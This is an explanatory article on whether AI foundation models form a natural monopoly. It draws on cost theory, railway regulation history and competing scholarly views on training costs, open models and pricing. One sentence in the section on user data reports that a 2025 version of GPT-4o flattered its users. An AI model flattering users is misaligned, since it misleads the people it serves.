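# Is AI a natural monopoly? Scale economies and the calls for regulation

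## What a natural monopoly is

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can meet all the demand at lower total cost than two or more firms could. Economists have long applied the term to railways, water mains, power grids and local telephone networks, where a second set of tracks or wires along the same route would mostly duplicate the first. The more recent question of whether AI is also a natural monopoly affects whether governments should try to keep the AI market competitive or accept a dominant supplier and regulate it. *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022) argues that some applications of machine learning may fit the description. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) finds that the market for the most capable foundation models tends toward natural monopoly. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind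 ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses.

Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on costs, not on the number of sellers. A lone seller may owe its position to a patent, a run of mergers or a much better product. A market with five sellers may still be a natural monopoly if a single supplier could serve it for less than the five spend together. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, a survey of the field, quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner as saying that what matters is "the relationship between demand and the technology of supply".

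### Subadditive cost

The formal condition is that cost be subadditive. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q in one firm, and suppose that two firms divide the same quantity into Q1 and Q2, so that Q = Q1 + Q2. Cost is subadditive at Q if, for every such division,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can produce any quantity that buyers might demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms sharing the output.

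The most familiar source of subadditive cost is a large fixed cost, money a firm must spend before it has any output to sell. In the simplest case, the total cost of producing q units is C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost and c is the marginal cost, the cost of each additional unit. One firm supplying the whole market's output, Q, spends F + cQ. Two firms spend 2F + cQ however they divide the customers, so the second firm raises the total by F. Marginal cost need not fall for this to happen, and here it is constant.

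Economies of scale are a narrower idea. A firm has them when its average cost falls as output grows, as it does here, where average cost is F/q + c. For a firm with one product, economies of scale across the whole range of demand guarantee subadditive cost, but cost can be subadditive without them. In one of Joskow's examples, total cost is 1 + q², so average cost falls until output reaches 1 and rises afterwards. If buyers want 1.2 units, a single firm would be past its most efficient size but would still spend only 2.44, while two equal firms would spend 2.72 in total. Two firms are cheaper only when demand exceeds √2, about 1.41.

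Economies of scope exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A company that uses the same model to plan holidays and to check computer code, two uses that Vipra and Korinek mention, pays for that model once. Where firms sell more than one product, subadditive cost requires economies of scope as well as some form of economies of scale. A firm might make each of two products more cheaply in bulk but still spend more making both than two separate firms would.

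A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. These effects arise on the buyers' side of the market and can draw customers toward one seller even where two sellers would cost no more to run. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give Facebook as an example but add that network effects have limits, since TikTok, X and Pinterest exist alongside it and MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook arrived.

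### A worked example

In AI the fixed cost is mostly training, which means building a model by running very large quantities of data through specialised chips. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, is mostly a marginal cost because every answer uses some computing time. Developers usually price inference by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Training costs most for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. A company that sells access to such an open-weight model pays for inference but can skip the training, so its fixed cost F is far smaller.

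These invented figures cover one model over its working life. Training costs $1 billion, and inference costs $2 per unit of one million tokens.

| | Market of 500 million units | Market of 5 billion units |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Total cost with one firm | $2 billion | $11 billion |
| Total cost with two firms | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Duplicated training as a share of the two-firm total | one third | one twelfth |

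The second firm adds $1 billion to total cost in both markets, so cost is subadditive in both. Growth in demand would change how much the duplication matters, but cost would still be subadditive, because the condition holds whenever duplication costs anything.

Whether a second firm can survive depends on revenue. If customers pay $5 a unit, each unit leaves $3 after the cost of inference. That margin totals $1.5 billion in the smaller market, enough to cover training costs for one firm but not two. In the larger market it totals $15 billion, enough for fifteen firms. If the cost of training rises to $10 billion while the larger market stays the same size, that $15 billion covers only one firm.

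Dividing the market's total margin by the cost of training gives a rough upper limit on the number of firms. The actual number would probably be lower, because fifteen firms selling the same product could each win customers by cutting prices, which would shrink the $3 margin. Even so, a market can meet the formal definition of a natural monopoly and have room for many firms. The number of firms AI can support therefore depends largely on how fast the cost of training grows compared with the market.

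The example also assumes that one firm can serve any volume at $2 a unit. Goldstein and Salib point out that a factory eventually reaches capacity, and a rival may then be able to build the next one more cheaply than the first firm could. This objection is stronger for data centres than for training, since a firm can copy a finished model onto new chips without training it again.

The breadth of the definition was a problem for economists long before AI. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2025) describes a controversy in the 1910s and 1920s, when most modern industries had heavy fixed costs and so counted as natural monopolies under the theory of the day. Some people concluded that public commissions should regulate large enterprises throughout the economy. In the 1930s, Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson separately offered an answer by modelling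 firms that sell partly different products. A firm whose product some buyers prefer can charge more than marginal cost and so recover its fixed cost, while close substitutes limit its price. Joskow observes that many industries of this kind can have several firms with "little cost sacrifice", and he separates the technical definition from the decision to regulate. McNish would instead rewrite the definition as a five-part test in which economies of scale are only one element.

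### Prices and entry

A natural monopoly creates a pricing problem. The textbook ideal is a price equal to marginal cost, because everyone who values a unit at more than the cost of supplying it then gets one. In the example that price is $2. But at $2 each sale covers only the cost of its own inference, not training, so the firm loses $1 billion whether it serves the small market or the large one. Two rivals with identical models could drive each other to that price, and neither would recover its investment. A government could cover the loss with a subsidy, but the taxes needed to fund it would distort other choices. Where demand responds little to price, as it often does for utility services, Joskow doubts that the subsidy is worth that distortion.

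An unregulated monopolist, by contrast, sets the price that brings the most profit, and some customers who would have paid more than the cost of serving them go without. If a unit costs $2 to supply and sells for $5, a customer who values it at $4 won't buy it. Economists call the benefit that nobody receives a deadweight loss. A monopolist may also waste resources by letting its costs rise, building spare capacity to deter rivals, or lobbying to protect its position.

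Average cost, the lowest single price at which the firm breaks even, lies between these two prices. It is $4 a unit in the smaller market and $2.20 in the larger.

Baumol (1982) argued in *Contestable Markets* that the threat of entry could hold even a lone seller to a price at which it earns no excess profit, without a regulator. A market is perfectly contestable when a newcomer can enter on equal terms with the incumbent and leave without losing what it spent on entering. If the monopolist in the smaller market charged $5, a newcomer could offer $4.90, take the customers, collect its profit and withdraw before the incumbent changed its price. To prevent such hit-and-run entry, the incumbent would have to charge $4 from the start. It would also have to avoid waste, since any unnecessary cost would give a newcomer an opening.

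Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and conceded that real markets rarely, if ever, meet it. The main obstacle is sunk cost, money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. An incumbent can ignore the costs it has already sunk when it sets prices, but a newcomer still has to decide whether to risk them, and that difference alone may keep the newcomer out. Joskow calls contestability "an intellectual diversion" that at best clarifies why sunk costs matter. He argues that the case for regulating prices and entry requires both significant economies of scale and long-lived sunk costs that make up a large part of total costs.

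A railway embankment easily meets that standard, since nobody can move it to another town. AI is harder to classify because only some of the investment is sunk. A company that gives up on a model can use its chips for other work or rent them out, but it cannot recover the money it spent on computing time for training. Whether that investment is also long-lived, like an embankment, depends on how quickly newer models displace the old one.

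### Railways and telephones

Governments in the United States and Britain at first expected competition to discipline the railways, and they often chartered several companies where one would have been enough. According to McNish, this led to too much track and repeated price wars. As with the $2 price above, a company that had already laid its line was better off accepting almost any fare that covered the cost of running the train than running it empty. The price wars ended when all but one rival went bankrupt, or when the survivors merged or formed a cartel, and customers then faced monopoly prices anyway. Early schemes to have several carriers share one line, as carts shared a road, were hard to coordinate.

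State legislatures began to set up railway commissions in the 1870s. In *Munn v. Illinois*, decided that decade, the US Supreme Court accepted that states could regulate businesses of special public interest in ways it would not allow for ordinary ones, but it never convincingly explained which businesses qualified. The economist Henry C. Adams offered a criterion in 1887, arguing that state control should extend to industries with increasing returns and no further. By 1894 another economist, Richard Ely, was listing railways, telegraphs, telephones, gasworks and streetcar lines as monopolies by nature, in which any appearance of competition was temporary.

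Under the resulting system, a commission typically restricted entry, so that no second network duplicated the first. In exchange, it controlled the company's prices and service quality and required it to serve customers on equal terms. The commission usually set rates to recover the company's operating expenses, the depreciation of its equipment and a fair return on its capital, which is a form of average-cost pricing. But the company knows its costs better than the commission does, and it has less reason to cut costs that it can pass on to customers. Joskow warns that regulation can cost more than the monopoly it is meant to correct. Narechania nonetheless looks to this tradition of rate and service regulation as a model for machine learning.

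Technology later weakened both monopolies. Railways had a large cost advantage in the late nineteenth century, but trucks eroded much of it from the 1920s. Wireless service became an adequate substitute for a telephone line. Baumol and Sidak (1994), in *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, wrote that cable television systems were beginning to threaten parts of the local telephone business, while other parts would probably remain natural monopolies. Policymakers came to divide several industries in this way. For example, they opened long-distance calling and electricity generation to competition but kept regulating the networks that competitors had to use.

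Controls sometimes remained after the monopoly had ended. Goldstein and Salib quote a textbook by W. Kip Viscusi and colleagues that lists this as one of the serious deficiencies of regulation and suggests that permanent natural monopolies are probably rare. Trucking also came under price and entry controls, although it never had the cost structure of a natural monopoly.

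## The case that AI tends toward monopoly

The argument that AI may be a natural monopoly predates OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made it in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, which dealt with machine-learning applications in fields such as medicine, communications and law enforcement. He concluded only that some of these applications may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development and computing costs and very strong network effects.

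### Computing costs and live data

Narechania argues, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that machine-learning applications "seem computationally subadditive" because training costs a lot and answering queries costs little. The claim covers only computing costs. A company also pays for sales staff and customer support, and those costs need not fall with size.

Narechania's other argument is that data from live users can favor the first company in a market. Suppose that a music service is the first to offer automatic recommendations. It learns which songs its customers skip, improves its recommendations and attracts more customers, who supply more data. A later rival starts without those customers or their data. Narechania wrote that an application that keeps learning from use might gain an "insurmountable lead" in the initial competition to become the market's main supplier. *An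 Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) repeats that passage and extends the argument to foundation models.

Live data improves quality, but it also affects cost, which is the basis of the formal definition of natural monopoly. If two companies split the users, each learns from only some of the queries and must spend more on other data or computing to match what a single company would have achieved. The single company's advantage lasts only while extra data keeps improving the product. If recommendations stop getting better after the first million listeners, a rival with a million listeners has caught up.

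Narechania also accepted that competition could survive in some of these markets. As Goldstein and Salib point out, the 2022 article concedes that the fixed costs of software are small compared with those of a power plant and an electric grid, so duplicating them wastes less. It also accepts that different products can coexist. For example, one song recommender might match songs by genre and another by lyrics, and each could keep its own listeners.

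The concession that fixed costs were modest soon became less accurate for the largest models. Narechania and Sitaraman cite some reports that put the cost of a single training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $10 million to $12 million. GPT-4 cost roughly ten times as much. Data was also becoming more expensive, as sites such as Reddit began to seek payment for text that developers had taken for free. Narechania and Sitaraman concluded that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models would emerge for each class of application, such as generating language or images. Having a few models is quite different from having one, however. If three companies each train a language model, they duplicate the cost, but customers can still switch among them.

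### The costs of a foundation model

Vipra and Korinek based their case mainly on costs. Writing in September 2023, when OpenAI was the clear market leader, they divided the costs of a foundation model into three kinds.

Pre-training, which produces the general model, is by far the largest fixed cost. It requires computing power, data, skilled staff and energy, and is estimated to have cost over $100 million for GPT-4. A developer or customer may then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples from a particular line of work. This costs much less, and the customer often already has the data, such as a hospital's treatment records. The last cost is inference, which is running the model to produce answers. One answer is cheap, but a business may need millions a day, so a company deciding whether to replace a worker has to consider the total cost of the answers the job requires.

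Because most of the cost comes before the first sale, a newcomer needs many customers before its average cost matches the incumbent's. Vipra and Korinek add in a footnote that a single producer would in principle be efficient, since training several large models to do the same tasks duplicates costs. This is the strict natural-monopoly claim, and it applies only to the extent that the models perform the same tasks.

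Economies of scope strengthen the argument. In 2023 OpenAI let outside companies connect their services to ChatGPT through plugins, so the same model could order groceries, search for flights and teach languages.

Vipra and Korinek gave data from users much less weight than Narechania did. They considered network effects "relatively minor" compared with economies of scale. Conversations with a chatbot produce training data, and people tend to write guides to using AI for the most popular model, but neither effect seemed large at the time.

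Moving first might also help a company keep its lead. Vipra and Korinek drew on 2005 research by Suarez and Lanzolla, who linked the strength of a first mover's advantage to how quickly the technology changes and the market grows. Vipra and Korinek expected the market for foundation models to grow quickly. They thought the technology advanced in occasional jumps, and that some of the apparent progress of recent years might have come from turning existing research into products. Under those conditions, an early leader stays ahead only by spending heavily on product development, marketing and distribution, which makes its advantage weaker than the self-reinforcing lead that Narechania described.

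### Scarce inputs and the frontier

The rest of the 2023 argument concerns inputs that a newcomer may be unable to get. The most expensive is computing power. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its performance, so developers can predict roughly how much more computing power a better model will need. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer to train and run OpenAI's models. Vipra and Korinek did not expect costs of this size to keep rivals out for long, but they expected larger models to create a serious barrier.

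They cited a 2022 projection by Lohn and Musser to show where costs might be heading. If models kept growing at the rate of the time, the computing cost of training one would exceed the GDP of the United States by 2036. The forecast is now old and is mainly useful for showing that the trend could not continue indefinitely. No company could pay such a bill, so spending would have to slow, or computing become much cheaper, well before that date. The projection is therefore of little use in predicting how many developers will remain when growth slows.

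Chips were also in short supply, and a few companies dominated several stages of their production. This gave model developers a reason to integrate vertically, by joining with companies at other stages of production or signing long contracts with them. Google trained models on chips it designed itself. Through its investment in OpenAI, Microsoft was the company's exclusive cloud provider at the time. Such a contract can secure a developer's computing power during a shortage, while an independent newcomer has to use whatever is available.

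Data raised a similar problem. Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate that the public internet held about 100 trillion words, compared with 1.87 trillion in the largest language model training set at the time. Professionally edited text was much scarcer, and according to one forecast, developers would exhaust it by 2024. Large technology companies also held emails, documents and videos that outsiders could not collect. Developers can generate artificial training data instead, but this uses more computing power, which is also scarce.

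Few people knew how to build a frontier model, and most of them already worked for the leaders. A newcomer had to pay them extra to join a company that was behind. Yet the field's history suggests that the company with the most talent does not always win. Google had more papers than any other organisation at the leading AI conference in 2019. Its engineers had also invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, but OpenAI was the first to make it a commercial success.

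Shortages of computing power and talent matter less to a company that isn't trying to build the most advanced models. It can train a smaller model on cheaper chips if it accepts a longer wait, and many more engineers have the necessary skills. Vipra and Korinek therefore claimed a tendency toward natural monopoly only at the frontier. They predicted that a few dominant companies would sell the most advanced models and might be able to set prices, while many others would compete intensely to sell less capable ones.

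A frontier monopoly's power would depend on what customers need. A company that wants to summarise routine emails can probably use last year's model, so the leader cannot charge it much more than that model costs. A company with a problem that only the newest model can solve has no alternative. The split prediction is therefore compatible with cheap AI for most purposes and monopoly prices for the hardest ones.

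### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023 a memo leaked in which a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", business slang for a lasting defence against competitors. One of the examples was Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had made by fine-tuning a small version of Meta's LLaMA on answers from ChatGPT. According to the memo, much smaller models could approach the abilities of large ones by training on the large models' output.

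In reply, Vipra and Korinek cited later research by Gudibande and colleagues, which found that such imitation models handled general questions well but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. They added that someone still has to recover the cost of the computing power behind an open model. But they accepted the memo's idea that secrecy about a model's design may not be the most important barrier. A company might instead dominate by controlling the tools, services and developers around its model.

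The reply is convincing about imitation, but a wealthy company could also catch up by training a strong model from scratch, then give it away. Meta had already released LLaMA 2 for free commercial use. Vipra and Korinek answered that open models still lagged behind the best closed ones, but this described the market in 2023 and gave no strong reason to expect the gap to last.

### OpenAI's lead shrinks

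Within a year the gap had narrowed sharply. By September 2024, 14 companies had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised their earlier paper to reflect a market they now called "fiercely competitive". *Economic Policy* published a version in 2025.

That count came from LMSYS, a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and choose the better one. The scores work like chess ratings, so the gap between two models converts into odds. OpenAI's best model had about a 52% chance of beating Google's on a given request, and a 57% chance against Meta's Llama 3.1, which ranked fifth and was free to download. The same formula gives OpenAI's model about a 68% chance against the original GPT-4, so the leaders had moved well past the old frontier while staying close to one another.

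Elon Musk's xAI took third place 17 months after its founding. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the market was contestable for anyone willing to spend enough. This is a weaker kind of contestability than Baumol's, because training is a sunk cost. The technology had also advanced more steadily than the 2023 paper supposed. OpenAI updated GPT-4 six times in less than 18 months, making it more than three times as fast and cutting the cost of a given amount of output by 92%.

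Many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, a price war in which firms selling identical products cut their prices to marginal cost, which would leave developers nothing to pay for training.

The leaderboard had shown that rivals could build a comparable model, but they need more than that to take customers away from OpenAI. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft, whose products also ran on OpenAI's models, received 30%, and Google received 7%. In September 2024, Korinek and Vipra still described OpenAI's lead in users and revenue as significant.

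### Market tipping

Korinek and Vipra wrote that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed as fierce as it was, but they feared market tipping, in which one or a few dominant sellers replace several competing ones. Many digital platforms had followed this course. A first mover attracted many rivals, and they all lost money for years in the hope of winning the market. Eventually most of the companies could no longer bear the losses and disappeared, and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

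On this account, low prices now are not evidence against a later monopoly, because companies may be accepting losses in the expectation that they will eventually dominate. This makes the theory hard to test while the market is still crowded, since heavy losses and falling prices would occur both in a market about to tip toward monopoly and in one that will remain competitive.

Korinek and Vipra argue that platform markets tip towards one dominant company because of economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback and users' reluctance to switch. Foundation models have similar economies of scale and scope, and their users are also slow to change provider. Network effects are much weaker, because someone who uses ChatGPT gains little directly when other people join. User data helps developers improve their models but is not the main source of better quality. Korinek and Vipra also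 cite Joshua Gans (2024), who showed that learning from data can favour the company that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough, so the first company to collect live data will not necessarily stay ahead.

The costs of frontier models are also rising far faster than those of platforms did. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for frontier systems is multiplying by about 3.1 each year. If the cost of one training run kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $350 billion in 2030 and pass $1 trillion in 2031. As with the projection for 2036, the trend would probably break first, because an industry's spending cannot grow faster than the whole economy indefinitely.

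As long as the investment needed to compete keeps rising, a market of any given size can support fewer and fewer frontier developers. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the market for generative AI was worth $3 billion in 2023. At constant profit margins, it would have to triple every year to support the same number of companies. They expected the market to grow quickly as models improved, but said it was unclear whether investment needs or expected profits would rise faster. Their prediction of concentration depends on investment needs rising faster.

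Korinek and Vipra did see early signs of a shake-out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and agreed to a $650 million licensing deal with it. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought an important reason was that the start-ups recognized their investment needs were rising. These deals fit the theory, but one would also expect three smaller companies to drop out of a young industry with more than a hundred notable language models.

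### The intelligence feedback loop

Korinek and Vipra's revision adds a force that digital platforms did not have. Programmers were already using foundation models in their work, including to build the next model. A laboratory with better internal models than its competitors can therefore make faster progress on the next version, which then helps with the one after it. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop. In the extreme case, a model could improve itself without human input and set off what I. J. Good described in 1965 as an "intelligence explosion", leaving one laboratory with a large monopoly.

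The loop speeds up the leader and widens the gap in capability only if models improve faster than the remaining research problems become harder. Better models make researchers more productive, but each advance may also use up the easier ideas. If the problems become harder too quickly, the leader slows down and its rivals can close in.

The leader's advantage in capability can grow even if the follower's delay stays the same. Suppose two laboratories have the same staff and chips, and each one's rate of progress depends only on the quality of its own best model. The follower will then reach every milestone the leader reached, always with the same delay. If the delay is six months and a new generation of models takes a year to build, the follower is half a generation behind. Once a generation takes three months, the same delay puts it two generations behind. Customers who need the best model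 would then have more reason to pay the leader's price.

The delay itself grows only if the leader has a further advantage, such as more revenue to spend on chips, and shrinks only if the follower can learn from the leader's work without repeating all of it. Before ChatGPT, most laboratories shared their findings about model design quite freely. Korinek and Vipra observe that competition has since changed that norm and made it harder for newcomers to catch up. A leader could also keep its best model for its own researchers and sell a weaker one. Comparing the products on sale would then understate its lead.

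## Open models, falling costs and the case against

The most direct case against treating AI as a natural monopoly comes from Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. They agree that training a frontier model costs a great deal and that answering a question costs little. But they argue that training costs are small compared with the revenue a model can earn, that rivals can match a frontier model some months later for much less, and that data from users no longer drives progress. Customers' tastes also differ, so someone who finds Claude better at code and ChatGPT better at mathematics may keep paying for both.

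Goldstein and Salib also consider the earlier economic studies out of date. One of these, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly and adapts them to the way developers produce foundation models. It then applies them to the 2024 market for pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. That was before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong model at a very low training cost, and before reinforcement learning became the main way of improving models. Goldstein and Salib rely on both developments.

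### Training costs and revenue

Goldstein and Salib argue that the fixed cost of training a model is too small, relative to its market, to shut rivals out. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at about $1 billion, a figure they describe as speculation, and the cost of inference for ChatGPT's 900 million users at perhaps $5 billion. They compare these costs with more than $10 billion in revenue.

The comparison concerns how many firms can survive, which is separate from the formal definition of natural monopoly. A second company that trained an equivalent model would still add $1 billion to total cost, as in the worked example. Goldstein and Salib come close to conceding this when they imagine that the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months in the nineteenth century. They write that a second line would still have been wasteful in one sense, but that the waste would soon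 have become insignificant.

On Goldstein and Salib's figures, about $5 billion remains after inference costs, enough for five training runs. This comparison overstates the room for competitors, because a developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the next model. Frontier companies lose a lot of money, and Goldstein and Salib attribute this mainly to investment in research and growth. They may be right, but a company that stopped investing would soon be selling an outdated model. Research is therefore a recurring cost of staying in the market, and the comparison should include it.

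Revenue has grown quickly since then. Goldstein and Salib cite a March 2026 report that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $25 billion. By August, Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026.

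Costs appear to have grown more slowly. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months, which means it nearly triples each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training costs have kept to the older trend, the market can support more frontier developers now than it could in 2024. Korinek and Vipra feared that investment needs would outgrow the market, but so far the market seems to have grown faster.

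However, room for several firms does not guarantee that several will share the market. Todd finds that Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so one company accounts for much of the recent acceleration. Investors also still cover a large share of developers' costs. OpenAI raised $110 billion in its February 2026 funding round, several times its annual revenue at the time. If investors became more cautious, smaller developers would have to fund themselves from their profit margins, and the case against natural monopoly depends most on those companies surviving.

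### The cost of following

Even if the frontier becomes too expensive for most companies, Goldstein and Salib expect competition from fast followers. They give two reasons.

Scaling laws are power laws, so each further improvement requires multiplying the computing power used in training. Suppose a model's error is proportional to C to the power of −0.05, where C is computing power. This exponent is close to what early research on language models found. Halving the error would then take about a million times as much computing power, while a company that used only a tenth of the leader's computing power would have an error only 12% higher.

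That small difference in error can still matter a lot to a customer. Suppose one model completes each step of a task correctly 99% of the time and another 98% of the time. They are hard to tell apart on a single question, but on a task of 100 steps that must all be right, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 13%. A slightly weaker model may therefore be a poor substitute in long, autonomous work, even though the scaling law makes it cheap to train.

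The second reason is that training methods improve. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every eight months. Their main example is DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained the model for just over $5 million, and V3 clearly outperformed GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and V3 in December 2024, a gap of 21 months rather than the one year that Goldstein and Salib give at one point. DeepSeek still did better than the trend, which would have brought $100 million down to about $16 million in that time.

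Critics object that the $5 million leaves out DeepSeek's research into how to train such a model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy the method for about $5 million. The reply holds for later followers, who can read DeepSeek's paper or download the model. But it does not show that DeepSeek, the first follower, caught up for $5 million, and it depends on someone publishing the method.

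The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance is falling, while the cost of reaching the frontier is rising. If both Epoch AI estimates hold, the leader's training cost doubles every eight months and the cost of matching an older model halves over the same period. A follower's cost then depends on how far behind the leader it is willing to be.

| Distance behind the leader | Follower's training cost as a share of the leader's current cost |
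|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% |
| 6 months | 35% |
| 12 months | 13% |
| 24 months | 2% |

Goldstein and Salib call a model that matches the leader's six months later "cheap". On these trends alone, it would still cost about a third of what the leader spends, or about $350 million if a frontier model costs $1 billion to train. A follower can spend less through cleverer engineering, as DeepSeek did, or by training on the leading model's answers. But catching up quickly costs much more than catching up later, and the cost rises as frontier models become more expensive to train.

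### How far behind open models are

Several developers are paying that cost. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on December 3, 2026 by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

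The lag has not steadily shrunk. At release, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. The lag also varies by subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

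Open models have stayed within a few months of the frontier for more than two years, even though training costs have risen. This is better evidence for Goldstein and Salib's argument than DeepSeek's training bill is. It also answers the doubt that Vipra and Korinek raised in 2023.

The supply of open models still depends on companies choosing to give away something expensive. Meta, for example, released its models partly so that outside developers would improve its products. Companies could stop releasing open models, and governments that now allow them could ban them. *The state of open source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open source, notes that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

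### Prices at the frontier

Vipra and Korinek also expected intense competition behind the frontier, so cheap near-frontier models do not refute their argument. The disagreement is over whether those models limit what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib think they do. They argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices for a task only until an open-weight model can perform it.

They support this by comparing OpenAI's prices. They write that o3, its best public model in January 2025, cost $10 per million input tokens, and that its successor GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August, an eightfold fall in about eight months. The dates are wrong. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini that January, released o3 in April and cut o3's price to $2 in June. The eightfold fall therefore took less than four months, and most of it came from OpenAI cutting the price of a model already on sale. Such a quick cut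 might reflect pressure from rivals, cheaper inference or a launch price well above cost, and the comparison doesn't show which.

The price of a given level of performance has also fallen. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that it is dropping faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This helps customers who are content with an older level of performance, but it is little evidence of how the price of the newest level is changing.

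According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price. An open model also came within two points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Some customers were therefore paying more than three times as much for slightly better measured performance. They may have needed the extra capability for long tasks, trusted Anthropic more, or not yet tried the alternative.

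A high price does not prove monopoly power, since a larger model may also cost more to run. Prices per token can also mislead, because one model may use many more tokens than another to finish the same job. If open models restrain the leaders, frontier prices should fall soon after an open model catches up, and by more than the cost of inference falls.

Cloutier and colleagues think this pressure is building. They say nobody used DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, for economically valuable work, but they think the newer Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March. If open models remain good enough at a fraction of the cost, selling access to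 closed ones may become a low-margin business.

So far, the leaders have kept their customers. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, an analysis by the economic consultancy Fideres, puts the combined usage share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at around 85% in 2025 and roughly 91% in 2026. These figures cover consumer products, where habit and brand matter more than they do for a business buying tokens in bulk. They still count against the claim that fast followers turn each advance into a commodity, because most consumers use one of three products even though they can get a model only three months behind the frontier.

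Goldstein and Salib's position also depends on the leading companies making some profit. To show that a company can be enormous without having market power, they sketch a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only about 1% as profit because competition is fierce. But if prices cover little more than the energy and computing needed to run the models, someone still has to pay to train the next ones. Goldstein and Salib answer that a leader earns extra profit in the months before followers catch up. Followers must therefore catch up soon enough to keep prices down, but not before the leader has earned that profit.

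### User data

Goldstein and Salib answer Narechania's argument about live data by pointing to a change in how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths problems. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can devise good problems and build virtual environments for the model to practise in, while records of ordinary conversations contribute little.

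Too much data of the wrong kind can even harm a model. In 2025 a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign of too much training on what users like. They allow that user data could become important again if models have to learn physical trades. A model might learn an electrician's work by watching through a camera as it directs a person doing the job. But the AI company might have to pay that person, who would be more like a teacher than a customer.

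User data could also become an advantage again in a more ordinary way. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault, the company may learn whether the repair passed the tests and whether the programmer kept it. Such a task is a hard problem with a checkable answer, which is what reinforcement learning needs. A company with many business customers could collect a large supply of these problems where its contracts allow it, while a newcomer would have to invent or buy them.

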